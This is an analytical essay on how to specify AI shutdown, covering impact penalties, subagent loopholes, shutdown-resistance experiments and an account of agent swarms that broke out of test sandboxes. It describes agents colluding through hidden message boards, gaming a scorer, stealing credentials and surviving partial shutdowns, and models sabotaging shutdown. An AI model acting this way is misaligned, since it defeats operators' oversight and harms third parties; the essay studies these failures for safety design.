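Operators would not need to inspect everything an AI had built if the AI made each thing with a working way to stop it. Yudkowsky proposes this for the AI that builds self-copying machines to paint a car pink. He calls a plan *abortable* if the AI can readily change it so that it has very low net impact on the world. The AI designs the painting machines from the start so that an "abort" instruction makes them all quietly destroy themselves, copies included, with as little further action by the AI as possible.

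The condition has to hold at every moment of the plan. One way to write it is:

impact(plan up to time *t*, followed by the abort) ≤ *ε*, for every *t*

where *ε* is the largest effect the operators will accept. Everything the AI has done so far and the extra steps that end it must add up to almost nothing.

A plan can fail this test even if finishing it would be harmless. Suppose the AI in the invented glass plant is replacing the reactor's cooling pump. If it removes the old pump first, anyone who stops the work in the next ten minutes leaves a hot reactor with no pump. The abortable version connects the new pump before disconnecting the old one, which takes more pipe and more time. ISO's standard requires the designers of an emergency stop to think through its effects in advance. With abortable plans, the AI has to do this itself for every plan it makes, including the many that nobody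 will interrupt.

Machines that copy themselves also leave very little room for error. Suppose there are a billion of them and the self-destruct mechanism fails in one in a million. A thousand survive, and if their number doubles every day, there are more than a billion again after 20 days.

The car is now half pink, and aborting the plan could mean leaving it like that, stripping the paint or finishing the job. "Very low net impact" doesn't settle which is right until someone decides what to measure the impact against.

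### Low impact compared with what?

Researchers usually test impact measures in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses gridworlds to compare three baselines.

The first is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the AI began work. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent can reach its goal without touching the dish, but under two of the three impact measures it took the sushi off the belt, because the world could not return to its starting state once the diner had eaten.

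Suppose the glass plant's AI has run for a year, made 50,000 panes and built a warehouse. If aborting meant bringing the world as close as possible to its starting state, the AI would destroy the panes and demolish the warehouse. It might also try to remove the windows that customers had already installed.

The second baseline is *inaction*, the world as it would be now if the AI had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the diner would have eaten it anyway. But in another gridworld, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. There, the agent often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. This is called *offsetting*. Arbital's article *low impact* gives a grimmer example, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's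 annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure. If the glass plant's AI put out a serious fire in March, restoring the world to this baseline in December would mean burning the plant down.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given the current state of the world. Every change counts once, when the AI makes it. The agent is therefore penalized for moving the vase at the same time as it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. In Krakovna's tests, this baseline avoided both the sushi problem and the vase problem.

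This baseline is good for a working AI but awkward for an abort. Once the plant's AI has started a ten-hour batch of chemicals, the batch is part of what will happen by default, so the AI is penalized for stopping it but not for letting it run. An abort consists of offsetting earlier effects, so a baseline that removes the AI's reason to undo its good work also removes its reason to undo the rest. Whether the AI should reverse something depends on whether people want it reversed, and none of the three baselines contains that information.

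Arbital's article considers a way to separate the wanted effects from the others without referring to human values. The AI could allow any consequence that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, but few lead to machines that go on copying themselves. This rule works badly for a shutdown, though. Operators who tell an AI to shut down a nuclear power station want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, not the typical amount for a shutdown.

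### Measuring what the AI could still do

An impact measure also needs a way to express the size of a change. If it only counts the things that the AI affects, all actions get the same maximum penalty, because every action eventually affects everything. The penalty then has no effect on which action the AI chooses.

Turner and Krakovna both measure changes in what the AI could still bring about. Krakovna's measure, *relative reachability*, compares how easily the AI could reach each possible state of the world from the present situation and from the baseline. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability across all states, with any gains counted as zero. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one. Under a simpler measure, based only on whether the AI could get back to the baseline, both get the maximum penalty.

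Turner's *attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. The designers choose *n* auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the AI's job. *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the highest score the AI could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ as the null action, the penalty is the average change:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

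The AI then tries to maximise:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward for its actual job and *λ* sets how much the penalty matters. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) also describes the penalty as an average. The 2019 paper adds up the changes and divides them by a scaling term, usually the total score the AI could still achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

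The reasoning is that very different goals often depend on the same things. A broken machine, for example, is bad for almost any goal that involves manufacturing. An AI that preserves its ability to achieve many unrelated goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the goal its designers should have given it, even if they gave it the wrong one. Turner and colleagues tested this with randomly generated auxiliary goals and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects, without anyone telling the agent which objects mattered. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to specify a safe stop without first describing human values, but the tests only involved agents moving crates and vases around a small grid.

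### When the penalty falls on a rescue

Suppose the cooling pump on the glass plant's reactor has failed, and the AI has one last chance to act before the vessel ruptures. The designers have chosen a single auxiliary goal, to make as many batches of coating as possible over the next month. If the AI does nothing, the reactor ruptures, and the AI could make only 2 batches with the remaining equipment. If it carries out a controlled cool-down, it could make 9.

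| Action | Batches the AI could still make | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | \|2 − 2\| = 0 |
| Controlled cool-down | 9 | \|9 − 2\| = 7 |

The safe action receives the whole penalty. If *λ* is 1, the AI will save the reactor only if doing so earns more than 7 points of ordinary reward.

Turner's scaling can make this worse because it divides the penalty by what the AI could achieve after doing nothing. Here that gives 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5. If the rupture were so bad that the AI could make only a tenth of a batch afterwards, the penalty for preventing it would be 8.9 ÷ 0.1 = 89. An AI that wrecked a healthy plant, reducing its score from 9 to 0, would get a penalty of only 9 ÷ 9 = 1. The designers can avoid this by choosing a different scale, such as the penalty for some mild action.

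One obvious fix is to ignore gains, as relative reachability does. The cool-down would then have no penalty, because it raises the score from 2 to 9. But Turner and colleagues penalise gains because otherwise the AI could disable its off switch without penalty. Suppose the operators are about to switch the AI off. Doing nothing would soon leave it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch and keeping all its abilities counts as a gain by comparison.

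Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with the inaction baseline in a gridworld with an off switch. Agents penalized only for decreases in reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for increases left it alone.

Under the formula, saving the reactor and disabling the off switch count as the same kind of act, since in both cases the AI keeps abilities it would have lost by doing nothing. People see a difference because they want the reactor to survive and the AI to stop, but the formula includes neither preference.

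The designers could change what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving along a winding road, where letting go of the controls at any moment would cause a crash. The AI would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say that this is hard to define independently of the task. In the glass plant, the designers could make the controlled cool-down the baseline. The cool-down would then have no penalty, and letting the reactor rupture would have a penalty of 7. This gives the right answer only because the designers have already worked out how to stop the reactor safely and put that into the formula.

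The timing of the comparison also matters. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, as in their experiments. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. In the experiments, the agent that used this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

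One solution is an *inaction rollout*. The AI predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. This penalizes both disabling the switch and rescuing the reactor. Under the one-step comparison, an AI that began the cool-down with 20 minutes to spare would receive a very small penalty, since it could still have started a minute later. With a long enough rollout, it receives the full penalty of 7 however early it begins.

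### A subagent with no measured impact

The penalty depends on what the AI itself could achieve, so the AI may be able to avoid the penalty by having something else do the work. Armstrong showed this in 2020 with gridworld examples.

In *Appendix*, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on. The designers don't want the robot to become that powerful, so they choose an auxiliary goal, which is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. The closer the robot is to a teleporter, the better it could do on this goal.

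At first the penalty works. The robot starts two moves away from a teleporter. If *λ* is high enough, it always stays exactly two moves away from one, so it zigzags down the corridor without entering an alcove.

Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot from nearby parts. The first robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then switches on the second robot and does nothing more, which also incurs no penalty. The second robot walks straight into a teleporter, which takes it to the blue button. The first robot prefers this plan if building the second robot is at least three turns quicker than walking.

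*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment, works out how much freedom the second robot gets under different versions of the penalty.

With the stepwise baseline and no rollout, the helper can have complete freedom. The first robot programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases. During those two turns, the first robot could still walk to the red button without interference, so switching on the helper doesn't change the first robot's ability to reach it. The first robot does nothing from then on, and its penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

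The inaction baseline turns a rule against having the power to do something into a rule against doing it. The second robot can walk right past the red button, which the first could not do without a penalty, but it still can't press the button.

Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade. If the first robot gives its only pair of legs to the second and can't give the second robot orders, the first can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty. Armstrong concludes that the loophole weakens attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit an AI's power, more than it weakens relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open.

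If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could send it to the red button, and this would count as part of the first robot's own power. To escape a penalty on gains, the first robot therefore has to give up some of its control over its helper. This is especially bad for anyone who wants to abort a plan, because the penalty gives the AI a reason to build subagents that don't obey a stop command. A penalty that also counts losses gives it a reason to build obedient ones, because a helper that takes orders can make up for abilities the AI has lost. Armstrong expects a capable AI to find a helper that satisfies both conditions, obeying just enough orders to keep the measured score level.

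He pushes the idea to an extreme with a small AI sealed inside a larger one. The larger AI promises to obey the smaller in circumstances that will never arise. The penalty applies only to what the small AI could achieve, so the larger one can gather unlimited power.

An AI can use the loophole even without a helper. If a robot disables its own ability to turn, it can walk past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

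Arbital's article describes a related problem, which it also credits to Armstrong. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each will do all of it if the other does nothing. Each can then reason that its own actions make almost no difference. If both were ready to cut off the gas network's other customers, neither would count as having much impact when the gas stopped.

### Could a better formula close the loophole?

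In the discussion of Armstrong's first example, one reader called this the main open problem in impact measurement but expected it to have a solution. The reader argued that a formula should be able to capture an AI's own power, since the obstacle is a design flaw and not the difficulty of describing human values.

A reader of the longer post was less hopeful, and thought the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people. Removing the comparison with doing nothing might close the loophole but would give the AI a reason to stop any person from becoming too good at one of the auxiliary goals. The reader gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and the reader expected real-world impact measures to need similarly complicated rules. Another participant replied that simple measures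 already scale to complex environments and that responsibility is a distraction.

The comparison with Carl works well for shutdown, whether or not it works for impact measures in general. An abort should recall the purchasing program that the AI wrote but leave alone a customer who happens to be buying gas for similar reasons. A formula that refers only to changes in the AI's abilities can't distinguish the program from the customer.

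Another possible fix is to penalise the AI for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. A helper about to press the blue button would then raise the penalty, because the first robot would be closer to achieving its goal. But almost any useful progress would also raise the penalty, so the AI might do nothing unless *λ* was low. This version would also miss side effects that don't affect the AI's job, such as a broken vase.

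### A utility function for "do nothing"

In his talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, Yudkowsky discussed a robot with a suspend button. He said one could suppose a utility function for "do nothing" already existed, but in fact nobody had one. "That's how primitive the state of the field is right now," he said. He didn't think finding one was the hardest problem the field would face, and said that for all he knew there might be an answer in six months.

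Three and a half years later, a LessWrong user asked what had happened, in a thread called *do nothing utility function 3 years later*. One person replied that most of the work so far was thought experiments with some mathematics. Another recommended papers on impact measures and a series of posts about them.

It was sensible to refer readers to this work, but neither Turner's paper nor Krakovna's supplies the missing utility function. Turner and colleagues assume that the AI has an action ∅ with which it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume an action that has the same effect as switching the AI off for a single step. Both formulas measure how far other actions depart from halting, so they can't be used to tell whether halting is itself safe, which was the problem with the robot arm holding a pane of glass.

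The questioner also suspected that an AI told to maximise its attainable utility over a set of random goals would start gathering power. It probably would, since power helps with most goals. Attainable utility preservation instead penalises the AI for any change in its abilities, including an increase, although Armstrong's robots show that the AI may still be able to gain power through a helper.

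### Choosing the size of the penalty

These measures are hard to calculate outside a gridworld. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of possible states. If each of the glass plant's 40 robots had ten possible positions, there would be 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, not counting the states of the furnace. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses learned estimates of the auxiliary scores instead of exact ones.

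*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original form of attainable utility preservation. The method requires designers to calculate the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose *λ* to meet a safety target, and gives no formal guarantee about how often the AI will break its limits.

Choosing *λ* is a serious problem for an abort. In Turner's gridworlds, an agent with *λ* above 1 never completed a task that ended the episode, because ending it removed the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal. The 2019 paper suggests that designers can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Suppose saving the reactor earns 1 point of ordinary reward and has a scaled penalty of 3.5. The AI will save it only if *λ* is below about 0.29. At that setting, the penalty for wrecking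 a healthy plant is less than 0.29 points, so the AI would wreck the plant for any reward above that.

An impact measure could still be useful just for listing a plan's largest effects for people to approve. Arbital's article suggests this as a fallback. At the plant, the operators could use such a list to decide which of the 300 purchase orders an abort should cancel. A reader of the article preferred to have the AI learn which changes people would object to. The AI could start with a crude rule that any big change might be important, then refine it.

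Yudkowsky objected that people can check only a limited number of effects. He imagined a team of ten, each able to make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting careless. The team could then make 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day, so if the AI noticed a catastrophic effect but ranked it 1,000th, nobody would look at it that day.

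## Stopping a swarm of agents

A group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They formed a *swarm*, meaning many agents that work in parallel and share what they find. In under six days of July 2026, they wrote each other so many messages that Yudkowsky's team of ten, making 440 checks a day, would have needed more than five months to look at them all. The published accounts describe in some detail how people stopped the swarm.

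OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way around them discovered they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages.

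*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Because the transcripts were so long, AI models had to do most of the reading, which leaves some findings uncertain.

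### What stopped, and when

| Date | Who acted | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing, because they advised that the test could continue | Agents with administrator access to the package store |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI | The old package store, with the agents' passwords and messages | The research model, which soon found another way to leave messages |
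| 12 July | Unknown | Many agents at once, including the main coordinators | Other agents, which went on to copy source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems | The remaining agents, still running at OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | The test, 22 administrator accounts and 311 areas of the store used for messages | Other work with the research model |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI | All known use of the research model and its close relatives | Copies of the model in locked storage |

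On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the test and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents kept going until their own traffic crashed the store late on 4 July.

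OpenAI then took the store offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and switched to a new copy without the old messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the first board existed. Deleting the board didn't remove anything the model had already learned from it.

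At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents ended at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, though partly because the attack had found nothing useful about the scorer. Other agents continued, and about 23 hours later they were copying Hugging Face's source code.

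A halt with subagents is hard to apply to a group like this, because the definition assumes that one AI gave the others their goals. Here, OpenAI had given every agent its own task, and the agents then gave each other assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. If the sample is representative, halting that coordinator and every agent that had ever worked for it would have left about 70% of the swarm running.

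Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and asked the cloud company Modal to lock them out of a customer's machine the agents had taken over. But the agents kept running. One took an error message to mean that a server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the rest of the board that a password had stopped working.

Only OpenAI could halt these agents, and it didn't yet know that they were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. After investigating a separate alert, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

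That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the test.

Stopping the research model took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version that was still getting a little use. OpenAI took several days to find all the models even though it owned them and controlled the computers.

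### What the agents left behind

The messages stored information so that no single agent had to remember it. When an agent's sandbox reset, its own memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages remained on the board.

Work could also pass from one agent to another. The agent that started the main board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and posted its research notes so the newcomer could take over. The newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents. If OpenAI had halted the first agent after the handover, the project would have continued.

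Some agents set up "trip-wires", small programs that activated when an agent handed in its answer and sent information about the scorer back to the board after the agent had stopped running. The end of a run was therefore part of the experiment, although halting an agent would normally reduce what it can do for the others.

On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. They could create new passwords at any time, so they didn't need to leave a program running. Halting every process on 18 July, including subagents, would therefore not have removed the danger, because the keys would still have been there for the next agent to find.

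Agents had also replaced a trusted file in the store with their own version, which would have run if a machine of the right kind had started or restarted and fetched it. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but restarting a misbehaving computer, normally a sensible step, could have made the problem worse.

An abort would have had to deal with all of these effects, some of which can't be undone. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed copies of other private data in public repositories. OpenAI and Hugging Face can delete the copies they know about and change the passwords, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the data.

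### How companies define "stop"

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. A monitoring system examines the agents' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes OpenAI's goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

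This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule is similar to how some remote-controlled machines stop when they lose their signal. It suits a test because pausing a test rarely hurts anybody, whereas stopping a cooling pump can.

If the new rule had applied to the 19 July alert, and staff had taken the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for checking, they would have paused the test by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 passwords and keys at 14:43 and created the new account at 16:48. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

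Even half an hour is a long time for a swarm. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. A time limit also doesn't help if the monitor misses the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten.

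When staff decide to intervene, they have to choose what to stop. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by the type of work, the type of agent or the task.

Several of these choices would have failed in July. Halting one agent would have stopped only one of 1,200. The research model accounted for about 95% of the roughly 700 attackers, so halting it would have left about 35 running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to everything the others had written. Halting GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have cut off OpenAI's customers. Halting the test would have worked best, because nearly all the attackers had started with a task from it. But agents in ordinary training runs had been leaving each other notes since May, so a swarm could also form across several projects.

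MuleSoft's product also blocks the credentials an agent needs. That goes further than ending the agent's computation, since any program the agent left behind would lose the same access. This works for credentials the company issued, but in July the agents were using Hugging Face passwords they had found on the public internet, which only Hugging Face could cancel.

Another proposal, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would build the stop into AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI's computing power even if the operators didn't know what it was doing. This could stop the AI very effectively, but it wouldn't affect keys, altered files or programs running on ordinary computers.

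### Which processes are the AI?

All these tools require someone to decide what counts as one AI. Gwern raised this problem in the discussion of Goldstein's draft, using the example of AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. If the AI is supposed to shut "itself" off, it is unclear what has to stop.

Shutting down an AI could mean ending the *forward pass*, the single calculation that produces the next piece of text. But a forward pass ends before the program has done anything with its output, so by this standard the AI is off after every word. Shutdown could also mean erasing every copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, but an AI can't do that if it reaches the model through another company's servers.

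Gwern also asked whether an altered copy of an AI is still the same AI. Engineers can compress a model, fine-tune it by training it a little more, or average its weights with those of another model. An AI that writes code might adjust its own training program and use it to train a new model.

The answer makes a large difference to when the July incident ended.

| If "the AI" is | It is off when | In July 2026 |
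|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The model has produced the next piece of text | Off after every word |
| One agent | Its run ends | The main coordinators were off by early on 12 July |
| The research model and its relatives | No version is running | Off on 29 July, as far as anyone knows |
| The weights | No copy exists | Not off, because OpenAI kept them in locked storage |
| The swarm | No agent can use the shared messages | Off on 20 July, if there were no other boards |

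Goldstein's suggestion that an agent is off once it stops adding to its memory gives a reasonable answer for the swarm, provided that the memory includes the message board. Agents were still adding to the board on 19 July, a week after the coordinators had ended, so by this test the swarm was still on. But a critic had objected that an agent could keep its notes in a different file, and the swarm did something very similar. The agents first wrote their messages in files, then switched to writing them in folder names after OpenAI wiped the store. Anyone who had defined "off" as the absence of new message files would have concluded that the swarm was off.

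Goldstein had also suggested relying on an intelligent agent's own idea of what counts as itself. The handover in July shows a difficulty with that. The second agent took over the same task and research but chose a name to distinguish itself from the first. Judging by the names, each agent treated itself as a single run. A shutdown based on that idea would have ended the first agent but left the second working from the first agent's notes.

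Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that whether an AI resists shutdown depends partly on whether the thing being switched off is the thing that has the goals. Ending a conversation is a shutdown if each conversation has its own goal, but not if every copy of the model shares the same goals, because other copies can carry on.

If a tester switches off one copy of an AI and meets no resistance, the tester may only have chosen the wrong unit. The paper's evidence comes from early runs of Schlatter's shutdown experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 attempts. The model resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

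Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The first change in wording affected only o3 among the models tested, and Thorstad also reported that small changes to the instructions had large effects in this experiment.

Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the others. Some crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information. Somebody testing one of these agents alone might have found no resistance to being switched off, even though the swarm was working hard to continue. The sacrifice may have been small, however, because the recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had little budget left or already expected to fail.

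Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to give them less reason to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this won't have that effect if the agent with the goals is a conversation or a swarm, because preserving the weights preserves neither.

### A legal unit

Arbel and colleagues propose using the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, as the unit, which doesn't require answering Gwern's questions first. An A-corp would be a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each official action would need a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AIs limited permission to act.

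AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal. The AI running an A-corp would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might use these resources for something else. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would tend to run out of resources and fail. Over time, according to the paper, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with one set of goals, however many copies and models it contained.

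The proposal is mainly about liability, but it suggests a way to stop a group of AIs. A court could freeze the A-corp's assets and cancel its certificate. In the invented glass plant, this would help with the 300 purchase orders, because suppliers could check whether the certificate behind an order was still valid. It would have done much less in July, because those agents were running on OpenAI's computers and using other people's passwords, so they didn't need to own anything or sign contracts.

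A more modest proposal in the paper would have been useful, though. Under *thin* identification, as the paper calls it, the law would connect every action by an AI to a responsible person or company. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the attack on 13 July, it could have asked OpenAI to halt the agents a week earlier.

### "Full shutdown" in California

California's legislature tried to define what a shutdown must cover in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as the "cessation of operation" of the model's training, and of any such model and all its derivatives "controlled by a developer".

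This settled several of Gwern's questions. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with limited fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A newly trained model would have counted only if it was large enough for the bill to cover it separately.

The definition covered only models "controlled by a developer", which left out stolen and downloaded copies. That was probably unavoidable, because a company that publishes its weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. The definition also left out everything that isn't a model, such as a contract, a password or a script.

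A full shutdown would probably have halted the swarm in July, because nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that a copy of either model was running anywhere else. But the keys would still have been in the package store, and the replaced file would still have been in place at the next restart. In the glass plant, a full shutdown would have been a plain halt. The bill directed developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it didn't specify what to do if a shutdown would do so.

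The bill's successor, SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no full-shutdown requirement. It makes large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how this applies to a system made up of millions of copies, or to one that creates subagents.

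The EU AI Act's rule on stop buttons, which doesn't apply yet, is closer to a shutdown requirement. The system must reach a safe state, but the rule doesn't list the processes that have to end. A provider could therefore comply without deciding whether a fine-tuned copy is the same AI, but it would have to know that there was a key in the package store.

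## Can shutdown be specified without intent alignment?

Operators who know about a forgotten key can add it to the list of things a shutdown must handle. An intent-aligned AI might point the key out unprompted, because it tries to do what its operators want. It is less clear whether operators could stop an AI that isn't intent-aligned without causing harm. Several researchers have proved theorems about AIs that shut down when they should, but most of these theorems assume that somebody has already decided what "off" means.

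### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, models shutdown as a short sequence of events. The AI acts, and a person decides whether to ask it to shut down. The AI then acts again and either shuts down or keeps going. *H* = 0 means the person has asked for a shutdown, and *S* = 0 means the AI and all its subagents have shut down. *U* is the person's utility at the end, where 0 is neutral.

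An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the person asks for a shutdown, the AI is certain to shut down. In symbols, *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold whenever somebody makes the request, even on an occasion when they normally wouldn't.
- *Vigilance*: the AI ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
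- *Caution*: if the AI always shut down, the person's expected utility would be at least neutral. In symbols, *E*[*U*<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

Caution is needed because an AI could be obedient and have vigilant operators, yet still make itself so indispensable that nobody ever wanted to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable AI is *beneficial*, meaning that the person's expected utility is at least 0. Some invented numbers for the glass plant show why:

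| | Ordinary day (90% of days) | Bad day (10% of days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always continues | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| AI always shuts down | 1 | −5 | 0.4 |
| AI shuts down when vigilant operators ask | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

Vigilant operators let the AI continue only if that is at least as good as shutting it down. The average in the third row therefore can't be lower than the average in the second, which caution keeps at 0 or above.

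Caution is weaker than harmlessness because it concerns only the average value of a shutdown. In the table, a shutdown on a bad day still does some damage. An AI would count as cautious even if shutting it down burst the reactor one day in a thousand, with a value of -900, as long as a shutdown had a value of 1 on each of the other 999 days.

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision. An alternative is *shutdown alignment*, in which the AI shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, whether or not they ask. A cautious, shutdown-aligned AI is beneficial too, but it may leave people with much less control.

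Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that some users like and others don't. One version leaves users alone and obeys them. Another manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down whenever it should, so it is shutdown aligned, but it isn't shutdown instructable. If users came to care only about whether it obeyed them, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it were off.

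The two properties become similar when the AI is unsure what people want. Under some further assumptions, including caution, a shutdown-aligned AI must then let people give an informed instruction, and must follow it. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that the AI already shuts down when people need it to.

Vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need to give it instructions. They therefore suggest approximations. To keep people vigilant, for example, AIs could debate the merits of a plan. For caution, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects, including attainable utility preservation, which can penalise an AI for rescuing a reactor.

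Obedience doesn't refer to human values, but it requires the AI to understand what shutdown is. The definition of *S* includes subagents without specifying what they are. Carey and Everitt write that the AI would ideally cease to influence the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". In the glass plant, these two aims conflict while the cooling pump runs at a speed the AI chose.

### An AI that is neutral about when it stops

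Even recognising resistance to shutdown can require knowledge of what people want. An AI can avoid shutdown by manipulating its user or by doing good work, and only the first is resistance. A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, gave a harder case, in which an AI whose job is to make money persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It is unclear whether the AI is doing its job or bribing its owner not to shut it down. Another reader suggested examining the AI's reasoning to see whether it had counted a lower chance of shutdown as an advantage.

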